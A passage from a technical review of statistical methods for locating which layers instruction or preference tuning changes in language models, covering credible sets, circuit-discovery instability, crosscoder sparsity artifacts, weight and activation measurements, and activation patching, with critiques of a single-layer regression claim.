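In a real sample, noise would change which layers the set contains and how many. At ρ = 0.99, even with z-scores at their expected values, the set for 80 prompts would contain fifteen of the sixteen layers, and layer 8 would have a probability of only 12%. *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) describes this effect in biomedical data, where highly correlated predictors split the probability, so each one can look weak. A reader who saw only the sixteen probabilities might conclude that no layer matters, but the credible set reports the layers as a group.

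A confidence set doesn't need a prior, and a researcher can build one from ordinary tests. For each layer, the researcher tests whether adding the other fifteen improves a model that already contains that layer, and keeps the layer if the test finds no improvement. If exactly one layer matters, the set will include it in 95% of samples. But the set can be large, and in the running example with 80 prompts it would contain eleven or twelve of the sixteen layers on average.

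#### More than one relevant layer

SuSiE models several effects by adding up single-effect models, fitting each in turn to what the others leave unexplained. It can then report one credible set per effect. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the variant most strongly associated with the outcome was irrelevant. It looked best because it was moderately correlated with two relevant variants and picked up their combined effects. SuSiE's first step put it in a credible set, but after ten rounds there were two sets, each containing a relevant variant and neither containing the misleading one. The lasso can similarly select an irrelevant layer that combines two relevant ones.

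In Wang and colleagues' simulations with one relevant variant among 1,000, 98% of the credible sets contained it, and the median set had three variants. With five relevant variants, 90% of the sets contained at least one of them, but the sets included only 37% of the relevant variants. A predictor outside every credible set may therefore still matter, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### What carries over from genetics to layers

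Researchers can report a set of candidate layers instead of a single layer, just as geneticists do with genetic variants, and some of the computation is easier with layers. SuSiE uses an approximation because geneticists have thousands of candidates. Sixteen layers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so a researcher could compute the probability of every one.

Layers also have a natural order, so it is reasonable to consider only runs of adjacent layers. Sixteen layers have 136 such runs. Spector and Janson's method, BLiP, takes the probabilities from any Bayesian analysis and searches a list of candidate regions, such as these runs. It looks for small, non-overlapping regions that each contain a signal, while controlling the false discovery rate. The data can determine the width of the regions, so the analyst doesn't have to fix a partition in advance.

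This is an advantage over testing halves of the network, then quarters, then pairs. Wang and colleagues observe that a method with a fixed hierarchy can return only the groups in that hierarchy. If the first split separates layers 1 to 8 from layers 9 to 16, the smallest group containing both layer 8 and layer 9 is the whole network, so the method can never return "layer 8 or layer 9".

Other researchers could check the result from published summaries alone. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) adapts SuSiE to work from each variant's z-score and the correlations between variants. For layers, the summaries would be sixteen z-scores and a sixteen-by-sixteen correlation table.

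The correlation filter carries over less well. Wang and colleagues discard a credible set if any two of its members have a correlation below 0.5, since such a set doesn't narrow anything down. In their data, most sets were clearly above or below that threshold. In the running example, layers 1 and 15 have a correlation of 0.49, so the filter would accept a set of fourteen consecutive layers. A limit on the number of layers in a set would be more useful.

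The fitting algorithm can also miss neighbouring effects that cancel. Wang and colleagues applied SuSiE to change points, places in an ordered series where the average jumps. As with layers, the correlation between predictors in this problem fades slowly with distance. When the average jumped and soon jumped back, the algorithm found neither change, because adding only one of them made the fit worse. It found both when the researchers started it from the right answer. A regression on accumulated shifts has the same problem if only layer 8's own increment matters, since that effect needs opposite coefficients at layers 7 and 8. Checking all 65,536 combinations would keep the search from getting stuck, though the data might still be too noisy to reveal the pair.

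The most important difference from genetics is that changes in earlier layers carry forward into the shifts measured at later ones. If one of two correlated genetic variants affects a disease, the other may have no effect at all, and a credible set should include the causal variant. But if tuning changed only layer 3, the best predictor could still be layer 10, and a narrow credible set around layer 10 could leave out layer 3. More prompts would make the set narrower without making it more likely to contain layer 3.

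### How to rewrite a one-layer claim

The regression could support a version of Chaudhury's claim, but the first step would be to test whether the sixteen shift lengths predict the outcome at all. That test is needed because the single-effect model assumes that one layer matters and will produce a credible set even when none does.

If the shifts do predict the outcome, the claim needs a set of layers and the assumption behind it. For the running example with 80 prompts, it could read:

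"The length of the activation shift predicts the outcome. If a single layer's shift accounts for this, that layer is probably one of 4 to 12. Layer 8 fits best, but these data can't reliably distinguish it from its neighbours."

Chaudhury's version would need its own numbers and should add that larger shifts were associated with lower values of the outcome. Its verb should be "predicts" rather than "determines", because every method in this section uses activations that the two models produced without intervention.

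## What happens when interpretability analyses are repeated

Researchers have repeated several analyses of model internals, including one on the same two Llama models that Chaudhury used, but they have not repeated Chaudhury's regression. Most of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of connections that supposedly carries out one task. It consists of edges, each connecting the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Searching for a circuit resembles using the lasso, because both reduce noisy measurements to a short list. A typical search scores every edge by how much patching it changes the model's output, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

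Researchers usually compare two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact effects are slow to compute, so most studies estimate them from gradients. With one common estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

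They then drew 100 datasets by resampling the prompts with replacement and searched for a circuit in each. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. The models were GPT-2 small and the base and Instruct Llama models that Chaudhury compared. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

The circuit found also depended on the search settings. On a task where the Instruct model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges. Neither looked better, since each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

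Some of this instability is less worrying than it sounds, because the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, and there is little reason to expect circuits that reproduce a behaviour badly to resemble one another. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which better estimates or more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits would remain equally good even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

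Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of the variation between circuits is noise and some reflects real differences. With a better scoring formula, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more. But when they found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's wording, with almost no overlap between the groups, so a circuit averaged over both wordings may not describe either group. Chaudhury's sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so the layer it identified as best overall could be wrong for both kinds.

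### Seven choices and two opposite answers

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on decisions that competent analysts could make differently. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices in combination, including the scoring method, the kind of patching and the evaluation metric, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads.

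The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median overlap between circuits was 4%. For the same model doing the same task, 47.9% of the statements named early layers and 43.6% named late ones.

Much of that contradiction comes from circuit size. Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges received the same statement, and the published counts imply that it named early layers. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges also always received a single statement, because they touch every component in the model. Most of the "early" verdicts therefore come from circuits so large that the label means little. Mahale acknowledges this problem and gives a fairer figure for circuits of equal size, where statements about layers alone differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore agree more often than random circuits do, but an analyst's choices still change the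 answer in more than a quarter of cases. The study covers one small model and one task.

Fixing the random sample of prompts lowered the 73.2% by only 0.1 percentage points, so resampling alone would have missed nearly all of this disagreement. The same limit applies to *Certified Circuits* (2026), which, much like stability selection, keeps a component only if a search selects it often enough under 1,000 random deletions from the data. Across 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 image classes, the mean overlap was 0.973. This is strong evidence that the procedure averages out its own randomness, but it doesn't show that an analyst using other settings would find the same components.

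### Unstable or interchangeable

A less worrying possible explanation for low overlap is that the model can do the task by several redundant routes. Two circuits could then share few edges and still describe the same computation equally well.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, which tests copying, the prompt contains a short sequence of words followed by a target word, then repeats the sequence, and the model must produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Two circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap was slightly lower for words of different frequency, which looks like evidence that the models use different mechanisms for rare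 and common words.

To test that, they started with the edges that appeared in every condition (the shared core) and added the edges specific to one frequency band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.

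The researchers checked that the transfer test did not always return "interchangeable" by building a case where the correct result was "different", a more direct control than most interpretability studies include. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on the first token. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same transfer test then gave −6% between the rules.

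The phrase "one mechanism" is still a little strong. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, the common-word circuits lose too much accuracy on rarer words to be full substitutes.

Mahale rejects interchangeability for a different reason. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. This objection is weaker than it looks, partly because the smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, so many of them may barely have performed the task. The largest were right on about 95%. Two such circuits with independent errors would have a kappa of zero but still agree on 90.5% of prompts,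 which would make them interchangeable for most purposes.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. But the circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The argument therefore depends on the transfer tests.

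Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and compared circuits that worked, while Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that didn't. Interchangeability is therefore credible for working circuits from one method, but unproven across methods. Good scores can't establish that circuits are interchangeable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods with 30 seeds on each of fourteen tasks. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, faithfulness, the usual measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model, was sometimes higher for the circuit that performed worse on new data.

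A circuit may be unstable, meaning that it depends on the sample or the settings, or interchangeable, meaning that it is only one of several right answers. In either case, finding it does not show that the parts left out were unimportant, so the dispute has limited importance for a localization claim.

### A comparison of base and tuned models with proper controls

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts that stated a false fact, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured how often the models' answers agreed with it. Tuning lowered this rate from 65–87% to 22–37%. They wanted to know whether tuning had changed which attention heads control this behavior or how much influence the same heads have.

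They decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 between the sets of most important heads as high and one below 0.3 as low. The overlap for the top ten heads was between 0.67 and 0.82, which means the sets had eight or nine heads in common.

They compared this overlap with the number of heads that two random sets of ten would be expected to share, which is 0.15 for the Llama model's 672 heads. They call this a permutation null, although they calculate the probabilities exactly instead of shuffling. One table gives the probability of exceeding the observed overlap instead of matching or exceeding it, so its p-values for heads are hundreds or thousands of times too small. The correct values are still below one in a hundred billion. Most of the important heads are in the upper half of the network, so a stricter comparison would draw random heads only from there, but the expected number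 shared would still be below one in each model.

Overlap alone doesn't show that the heads matter, so Pandere and colleagues disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt's false fact. For comparison, they also disabled ten random sets of five heads from the upper half. In the base version of Gemma, disabling the chosen heads lowered the rate of following the prompt by 83 percentage points, while the random sets averaged no change, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chosen heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets in all six models. For heads that favoured the model's own memory, this was true in only four of the six.

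The paper also shows that the overlap between base and tuned models depends on how many edges are compared. For the ten most important edges, the overlap was 0.67 in all three families, which counts as high. For the top 50, it was high only in Llama, and for the top 1,000 it wasn't high in any family.

### How a sparsity penalty invented differences

The closest parallel to the lasso problem comes from crosscoders, which researchers use to find what fine-tuning added. A crosscoder is a dictionary of concepts trained jointly on the activations of a base model and a chat model at one layer. Each entry, or latent, has one activation f_j(x) for a given text and two vectors, d_j(base) and d_j(chat), which represent the concept in the two models. Adding up a model's vectors, each weighted by its latent's activation, should reconstruct that model's activations. If a latent's base vector is close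 to zero, the natural interpretation is that chat tuning created the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models have. The original crosscoder keeps few latents active by adding an L1 penalty, the same type as the lasso's:

f_j(x) × (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

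One of the two ways this can go wrong is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept's vector should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty shortens each vector by up to 0.2, as it would a lasso coefficient at λ = 0.2, the chat vector keeps a length of 0.8 and the base vector becomes exactly zero. The concept then looks absent from the base model, when it is only weaker there.

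The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only latent and a separate base-only one instead of a single latent for both models. The total penalty is the same either way, just as a lasso's penalty stays the same when it splits one coefficient between two layers. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

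To detect false chat-only latents, they asked how well each one could explain the base model's activations without any penalty. This means choosing the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j(chat) − h_base(x_i)‖²

and dividing it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Separate ratios for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. In Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed these checks.

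The replacement, BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch of texts and doesn't penalize vector length, so splitting a shared concept takes two of those places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents that remained really were specific to the chat model.

A causal test supported this finding. The researchers added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which latents would close more. With all their latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The L1 penalty had made the chat-specific labels unreliable without hurting the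 predictions, so a check of overall fit would not have revealed the problem.

The study covers only middle layers of small models, and its method can't tell a new concept from an old one that tuning made active in new situations. But its warning applies directly to a lasso over layers, because a coefficient may be zero because of the penalty rather than the model. The equivalent check is to run single-layer regressions, which Chaudhury mentions but doesn't report. The study's remedy is less useful here. Limiting the regression to one layer would stop it from splitting an effect between layers 8 and 9, but wouldn't help to choose between them.

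### From thousands of edges to sixteen layers

The overlap figures can't be applied directly to layer selection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Mahale's analysis, and random circuits of the median size would overlap by only 0.3%. With sixteen layers, two random choices of a single layer agree 6% of the time, and their overlap is always 0 or 1. An average overlap of 0.8 would require the lasso to choose the same layer in about 89% of the resampled datasets.

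The null for overlap also needs to change. Random sets are a reasonable comparison for attention heads but not for layers, because neighbouring layers tend to score alike and the top layers usually form a run. If two analyses each select four of sixteen layers, random sets would share at least three layers 2.7% of the time, while random runs of four adjacent layers would do so 22% of the time. Using random sets as the null would therefore make overlap that comes from neighbouring layers scoring alike look like replication.

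Redundancy means different things for circuits and for layers, so evidence that circuits are interchangeable is not evidence that neighbouring layers do the same work. Two circuits can be parallel routes to the same answer, but layers 8 and 9 are in series, and their shifts are alike because changes accumulate from one layer to the next.

Mahale's design, though, would be easy to copy. Chaudhury's description allows two choices of final token and at least three outcomes. Combining these with a choice between accumulated shifts and increments, and two rules for choosing λ, gives 24 regressions, which would take seconds to run once the measurements exist. All 24 would use the same 80 pairs, so resampling would still be needed even if they agreed, but disagreement would be enough reason to withdraw a claim about one layer.

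## Direct measurements of change in weights and activations

Researchers can find where fine-tuning changed a model by measuring the change at every layer and reporting all the results, instead of using sparse regression to select a few layers. Studies that do this have found the largest change at different layers, partly because they measure different things.

### Changes in the weights

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured weight changes in eight pairs of base and instruct models, including the Llama-3.2-1B pair that Chaudhury used. For each set of weights in a layer, Wang divided the size of the change by the size of the original weights,

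‖W_tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

and averaged these ratios over the layer. In the Llama-3.2-1B pair, the average was between 0.12 and 0.17 in all sixteen layers, so no layer's weights changed much more than any other's. This pair had the largest overall change of the eight. In Mistral-7B the mean was only 0.006.

Similar weight changes can have very different effects. Wang moved one layer at a time from its tuned weights back to its base weights and measured how well the 1B model predicted Wikipedia text. Moving any of layers 2 to 14 made no difference, while moving the last layer raised the loss by up to 2.76 nats. But moving all sixteen layers back raised it by 2.68 nats, and a complete base model should not predict text that badly. The increase therefore probably comes from combining base layers with the tuned model's output stage.

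Preference tuning can also leave most weights unchanged while still changing some in every layer. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after DPO or reinforcement learning. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left only 6–15% unchanged. Nearly all layers had a similar share of changed weights. Rounding probably inflates the unchanged share. At the precision of these models, the nearest values to a weight of 0.01 are about 0.00006 away, so saving the model can round away a much smaller update.

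The depth profile also depends on the tuning method. *NormTune* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with parameter-efficient methods, which train relatively few parameters. On reasoning tasks, the parameter-efficient methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers. Totals for whole layers can also hide differences within a layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that in three Llama models, instruction tuning changed the feed-forward parts more than the attention parts.

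### Weight changes and performance gains

The largest study of this kind is Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues' *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025). They did 1,070 supervised fine-tuning runs on twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets that covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. At each depth, they correlated the size of the weight change with the model's overall gain in accuracy. Weight changes were larger closer to the output, but their correlation with accuracy gains was strongest about 0.6 of the way through the network.

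In a sixteen-layer model numbered from 0, that is layer 9, next to Chaudhury's layer 8. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Chaudhury compared prompts within one pair of models, while Harada and colleagues compared whole models on benchmark accuracy. The Harada runs also share a small number of base models and datasets, so they amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations. The training data may be a common cause, because models gained more from text that the base model already predicted well, and such text could also affect how far the weights move. Longer or more aggressive training probably moves all the layers together, which would make the correlations at 0.5 and 0.6 of the depth hard to tell apart.

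Harada and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the activations occupied at each layer. The estimates for the tuned and base models began to differ sharply about 60% of the way through the layers. The difference lasted through to the output rather than peaking and then shrinking, as one would expect if later layers carry earlier changes forward.

### SPINAL and the last ten layers

In *Scaling-law and Preference Integration in Neural Alignment Layers*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared DPO-tuned models from five families (Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen) with their base models. They concluded that the change from DPO is concentrated much later in the network, in the final layers, typically 21 to 30. Like Chaudhury, they took text from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured activations at the last token.

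Their diagnostic, SPINAL, combines two measurements at each layer. The first is an exponent, α, for how quickly the variation in activations falls off from the most important direction to the least. The second is how far the model's prediction moves between adjacent layers. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, they apply the model's output matrix to it, a technique called the logit lens. If p_ℓ(y) is the resulting probability of token y, the distance is

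2 arccos( Σ_y √(p_ℓ(y) p_(ℓ+1)(y)) )

This distance is 0 for identical predictions and π for predictions with no tokens in common. The main statistic adds up the rise in α and the fall in the distance (divided by π) over the last ten layers. It was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.119 for Qwen to 0.184 for Phi-2.

Das and colleagues fixed the window at the last ten layers in advance and report no score for any other, so these numbers can't show that the change is concentrated there. They propose sliding the window along the network as a future test. Their layer-by-layer plot for Llama-3.2-3B and its Instruct version, where α changed most in the late layers, is better evidence. They also randomized the top layers of Phi-2, and the statistic fell to 0.051. But randomizing the layers being measured would disturb the statistic no matter which layers tuning had changed.

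The last ten layers also received 56–64% of the training gradient. In a 30-layer model, an even spread would give them a third. However, the main formula squares the gradient norms before computing shares, so a 60% share would mean that the norms in the last ten layers were only 1.7 times those elsewhere.

The calculations also have problems. The abstract defines α as the rate at which the variation falls off, but the computing recipe uses the reciprocal of that rate. One rises when the other falls, so it is unclear whether DPO concentrated the activations in fewer directions or spread them over more. The overall SPINAL score adds the gradient share and a measure of smoothness. Applying the published weights to the published components gives Phi-2 a score of about 0.44, but the paper lists 0.779. I would treat SPINAL as a reason to examine the final layers, not as a measurement of how much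 of DPO's effect is there. Das and colleagues call it a diagnostic and make no causal claim.

### Peaks at layers 14, 20 and 30

*GRAFT* (ICML 2026) reports that the changes peak at different depths in different models. *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach in more detail. Both papers compare the same four pairs of instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models on the same 20,439 prompts and find the same peaks, so they aren't independent evidence.

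The measure is called torsion. For each layer, Saha and colleagues compute a matrix M of covariances between the activations there and those at the next layer. They then take the size of

(M − Mᵀ) / 2

which is meant to capture rotation from one layer to the next. The peak is the layer where preference tuning increased torsion the most. All four models have 32 layers.

| Model | Average peak layer | Standard deviation over prompts |
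|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 30.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14.2 | 3.1 |

Saha and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, but the tuning recipe seems at least as good an explanation. Tülu 3 8B is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so these two models have the same architecture, yet their average peaks are ten layers apart. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which agree closely, both come from the Allen Institute for AI and had similar preference tuning. The Mistral result also fits poorly with SPINAL, since Saha and colleagues classify that model's tuning as DPO-style and its peak is well before the last ten layers.

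Llama's average peak layer of 20 is misleading. If the peaks were scattered at random over 32 layers, their standard deviation would be about 9. The standard deviation is 13.4, which is possible only if most prompts peaked near one end of the network or the other. With this average and standard deviation, fewer than a quarter of prompts can have peaked between layers 10 and 23, so an intervention aimed at layer 20 would target a layer where few prompts peaked.

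The changes are also small, at 0.002 to 0.008 against a baseline torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99. Comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, so numerical noise doesn't explain the changes. A stronger control would be to train the same model on ordinary text for as long. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using a measure of how widely a weight update spreads over different directions. In a Qwen model, instruction tuning scored 0.097, while training on Wikipedia text and on code scored 0.093 and 0.094. Without those two runs, the 0.097 could have looked specific to instruction tuning.

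### Predicting critical layers before fine-tuning

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict before fine-tuning which layers would matter. For each layer of a chat or instruct model, they averaged its CKA with nearby layers. A low average means the activations change a lot around that layer. In the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the main shift was between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets.

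They then gave five such models further supervised fine-tuning on each dataset. They replaced short runs of layers in the tuned models with their versions from before this tuning and measured the loss. Replacement tended to hurt most where the original model's activations had changed most, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97.

Both quantities cover several adjacent layers at a time, which makes a strong rank correlation easier to get by chance and means the method identifies a region rather than a single layer. The correlations were also much weaker for the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. Chaudhury's comparison starts from a base model, so this method helps little in predicting where tuning changed it.

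### Why the depths differ

Weight changes show where training edited the model, while activation differences also include the effects of edits in earlier layers. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, updating only selected parameters, most of them in the lower layers. Yet the tuned and base models' predictions, read off at each layer with the logit lens, differed most in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues found that activations differed most in the final layers, but those differences could likewise include the effects of changes in earlier layers.

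A large weight distance needn't mean a large change in function, because different weights can compute the same function. Wang multiplied some of the scaling factors in a layer by random numbers between 0.5 and 2, and divided the weights applied to the results by the same numbers. This left the output unchanged but made the relative weight change in the attention part 7 to 23 times as large. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale a layer like this, however.

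For activations, the choice of scale can move the peak. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so a shift of a given length is a smaller proportion of it in later layers. These invented numbers show what can happen:

| Layer | Length of base model's state | Length of activation shift | Shift as a share of the state | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
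| 8 | 20 | 3.0 | 15% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 50 | 6.5 | 13% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 100 | 8.0 | 8% | 1.5 |

The shift is longest at layer 16 and largest relative to the state at layer 8, but it grows most between layers 8 and 12. A paper could correctly name any of these depths, depending on its measure. The relative shift is probably the closest measure of the effect on the next layer's input, because most current models rescale the state before each layer. Growth is a closer measure of what changed at a particular depth, but it tracks only the shift's length and can miss a change in its direction.

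Chaudhury's regression used yet another scale. It standardized the shifts, which removes all information about which layers have the largest ones. Suppose that tuning adds the same vector at layer 8 on every prompt, and this vector causes the new behaviour. If nothing else has changed by that point, the shift at layer 8 has the same length every time and can't predict any difference between prompts. A regression on standardized shifts would then fail to identify layer 8, even though a plot of average shifts would show it.

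### A full curve and a short list

A curve of single-layer correlations would improve on a lasso's list because it shows how close the other layers' correlations are to the highest one. In the running example, with ρ = 0.95, the lasso would ideally select only layer 8 and set the other fifteen coefficients to zero. The curve would show a broad hump, with expected correlations with the outcome of 0.45 at layer 8, 0.42 at layers 7 and 9, 0.31 at layer 1 and 0.30 at layer 16.

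The peak of the curve, however, is no more reliable than the lasso's first choice, because they are the same layer. With 80 prompts, that layer is layer 8 only about 45% of the time. Even layers 1 and 16, at the ends of the network, are hard to rule out, because their expected gaps from layer 8 are only about 1.7 and 1.8 times the standard errors of those gaps. An analyst who plots such a curve should therefore give the uncertainty of each layer's difference from the peak. Error bars on the separate correlations would ignore how strongly the correlations of neighbouring layers vary together.

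A broad hump also doesn't mean that many layers matter. If layers 5 to 11 had equal effects and the peak were still 0.45, the expected correlations at layers 1 and 16 would be 0.34 and 0.33 instead of 0.31 and 0.30. With 80 prompts, the two curves would be practically indistinguishable.

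## Experiments that swap, patch or train selected layers

In an intervention, the researcher chooses which layer to change, so the result doesn't depend on finding prompts where neighbouring layers happen to differ. This avoids the main weakness of a regression on activation shifts. But researchers use several different kinds of intervention to locate behaviour, and a layer can pass one test and fail another.

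| Experiment | What the researcher does | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies one model's activations at a layer into the other model | The later layers can use something in the copied activations |
| Weight swapping | Gives a layer or block the other model's weights | The changes to those weights matter, given the layers around them |
| Ablation | Removes or disables a layer | The model needs the layer, whether or not tuning changed it |
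| Selective training | Trains some layers and freezes the rest | Changes to those layers are enough to produce the behaviour |
| Fitted edit | Searches for the best edit at a chosen place | Some edit at that place can produce the behaviour |

### The height and slope of a patching curve

Chaudhury patched activations from the tuned model into the base model. Patching the middle layers raised the preference margin most, while patching the early and late layers had little effect.

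A patch of the whole residual stream also carries in every earlier change. Suppose the researcher copies the tuned model's stream after layer ℓ at every token, and call the resulting margin P(ℓ). The base model's layers above ℓ then compute exactly what they would in a hybrid with tuned layers up to ℓ and base layers after it. P(8) therefore includes the effects of tuning on layers 1 to 8. The contribution of layer 8 itself, in this hybrid, is

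P(8) − P(7)

If P were 1.0 at layer 6, 5.0 at layer 7 and 5.5 at layer 8, the curve would be highest at layer 8, but layer 7 would have contributed eight times as much as layer 8 (4.0 versus 0.5).

After a full patch at the last layer, the only parts of the base model still in use are its final rescaling and output matrix, so the margin should be close to the tuned model's. If the effect instead falls to nearly zero there, there are three possible explanations. The tuned model's margin may be hardly higher than the base model's, which would make the peak in the middle a property of the hybrids. The base model's output stage may work poorly with the tuned layers, which is a real possibility for this pair because Wang's weight swaps suggested a mismatch in the opposite combination. Or the patch may not have covered every token.

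The tuned model's unpatched margin would help to separate these explanations and put the size of the effect in context. If Chaudhury's average effect of 160.3 at layer 9 is in natural-log units, the patch multiplied the odds in favour of the preferred response by about 4 × 10^69. If the patch raised the base model's margin by much more than the gap between the two models' unpatched margins, that would suggest it was disrupting the base model as well as transferring tuned behaviour.

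### Which tokens the patch covers

In describing the method, Chaudhury doesn't say which token positions were patched, and the shape of the curve could depend on this. Patching only the last token of the response would have no effect at any layer, because the state there affects only predictions of what comes after the response. Patching only the last token of the prompt would have an effect, but mostly through later layers, where the response tokens can attend to that position.

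That alone could produce a peak in the middle. Suppose tuning adds equally to the shift at each of sixteen layers, and every later layer is equally able to read the patched position. The effect is then proportional to the number of layers that have contributed to the shift times the number still to come. This product is 15 after the first layer, 64 after the eighth, 63 after the ninth and 0 after the last. The curve would peak in the middle even though tuning had changed every layer by the same amount. (The model ignores the direct effect on the first response token, which would keep the last value above zero.)

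Studies that patch different positions separately show how much the choice of position matters. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) copies states between two prompts that differ only in their instruction. It tests the instruction's key words and the final token before the answer separately, and includes a negative control for effects that come from position alone.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports similar experiments with base and fine-tuned models. In one, which used OLMo 2 and summaries of textbooks, the base model scored −0.12 on the study's measure and the tuned model −0.50. Copying the tuned model's states into the base model for only the text being processed had little effect at any of the twelve layers tested, with scores between −0.17 and −0.05. Copying the states for all positions at layer 6 moved the score to −0.48, closing nearly the whole gap, an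 effect that patching only the text would have missed.

The study also found hybrids that overshot the tuned model's score. In another comparison, copying the tuned model's states after the text at layer 12 into the base model gave a score of −0.48, while the tuned model itself scored −0.04. A large patching effect can therefore come from combining two models that were never trained together.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) handles this by first copying states between two versions of a model on the same arithmetic problem, then measuring the effect of a different problem relative to that baseline. Chaudhury can't subtract such a baseline because the change of model is the effect under study, but did patch randomized activations as a control. This control would be most informative if the randomized shift had the same length as the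 real activation shift at every patched token.

The comparison of source variants has a further problem. Chaudhury patched in activations from the tuned model's run on either the preferred or the rejected response. Activations from the preferred response raised the margin across layers, and those from the rejected response lowered it. But activations recorded while a model processes a response contain information about that response's words, so they might favour that response even if they came from the base model. The base model's own activations for the same responses would be a useful control.

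### When a late change needs the earlier ones

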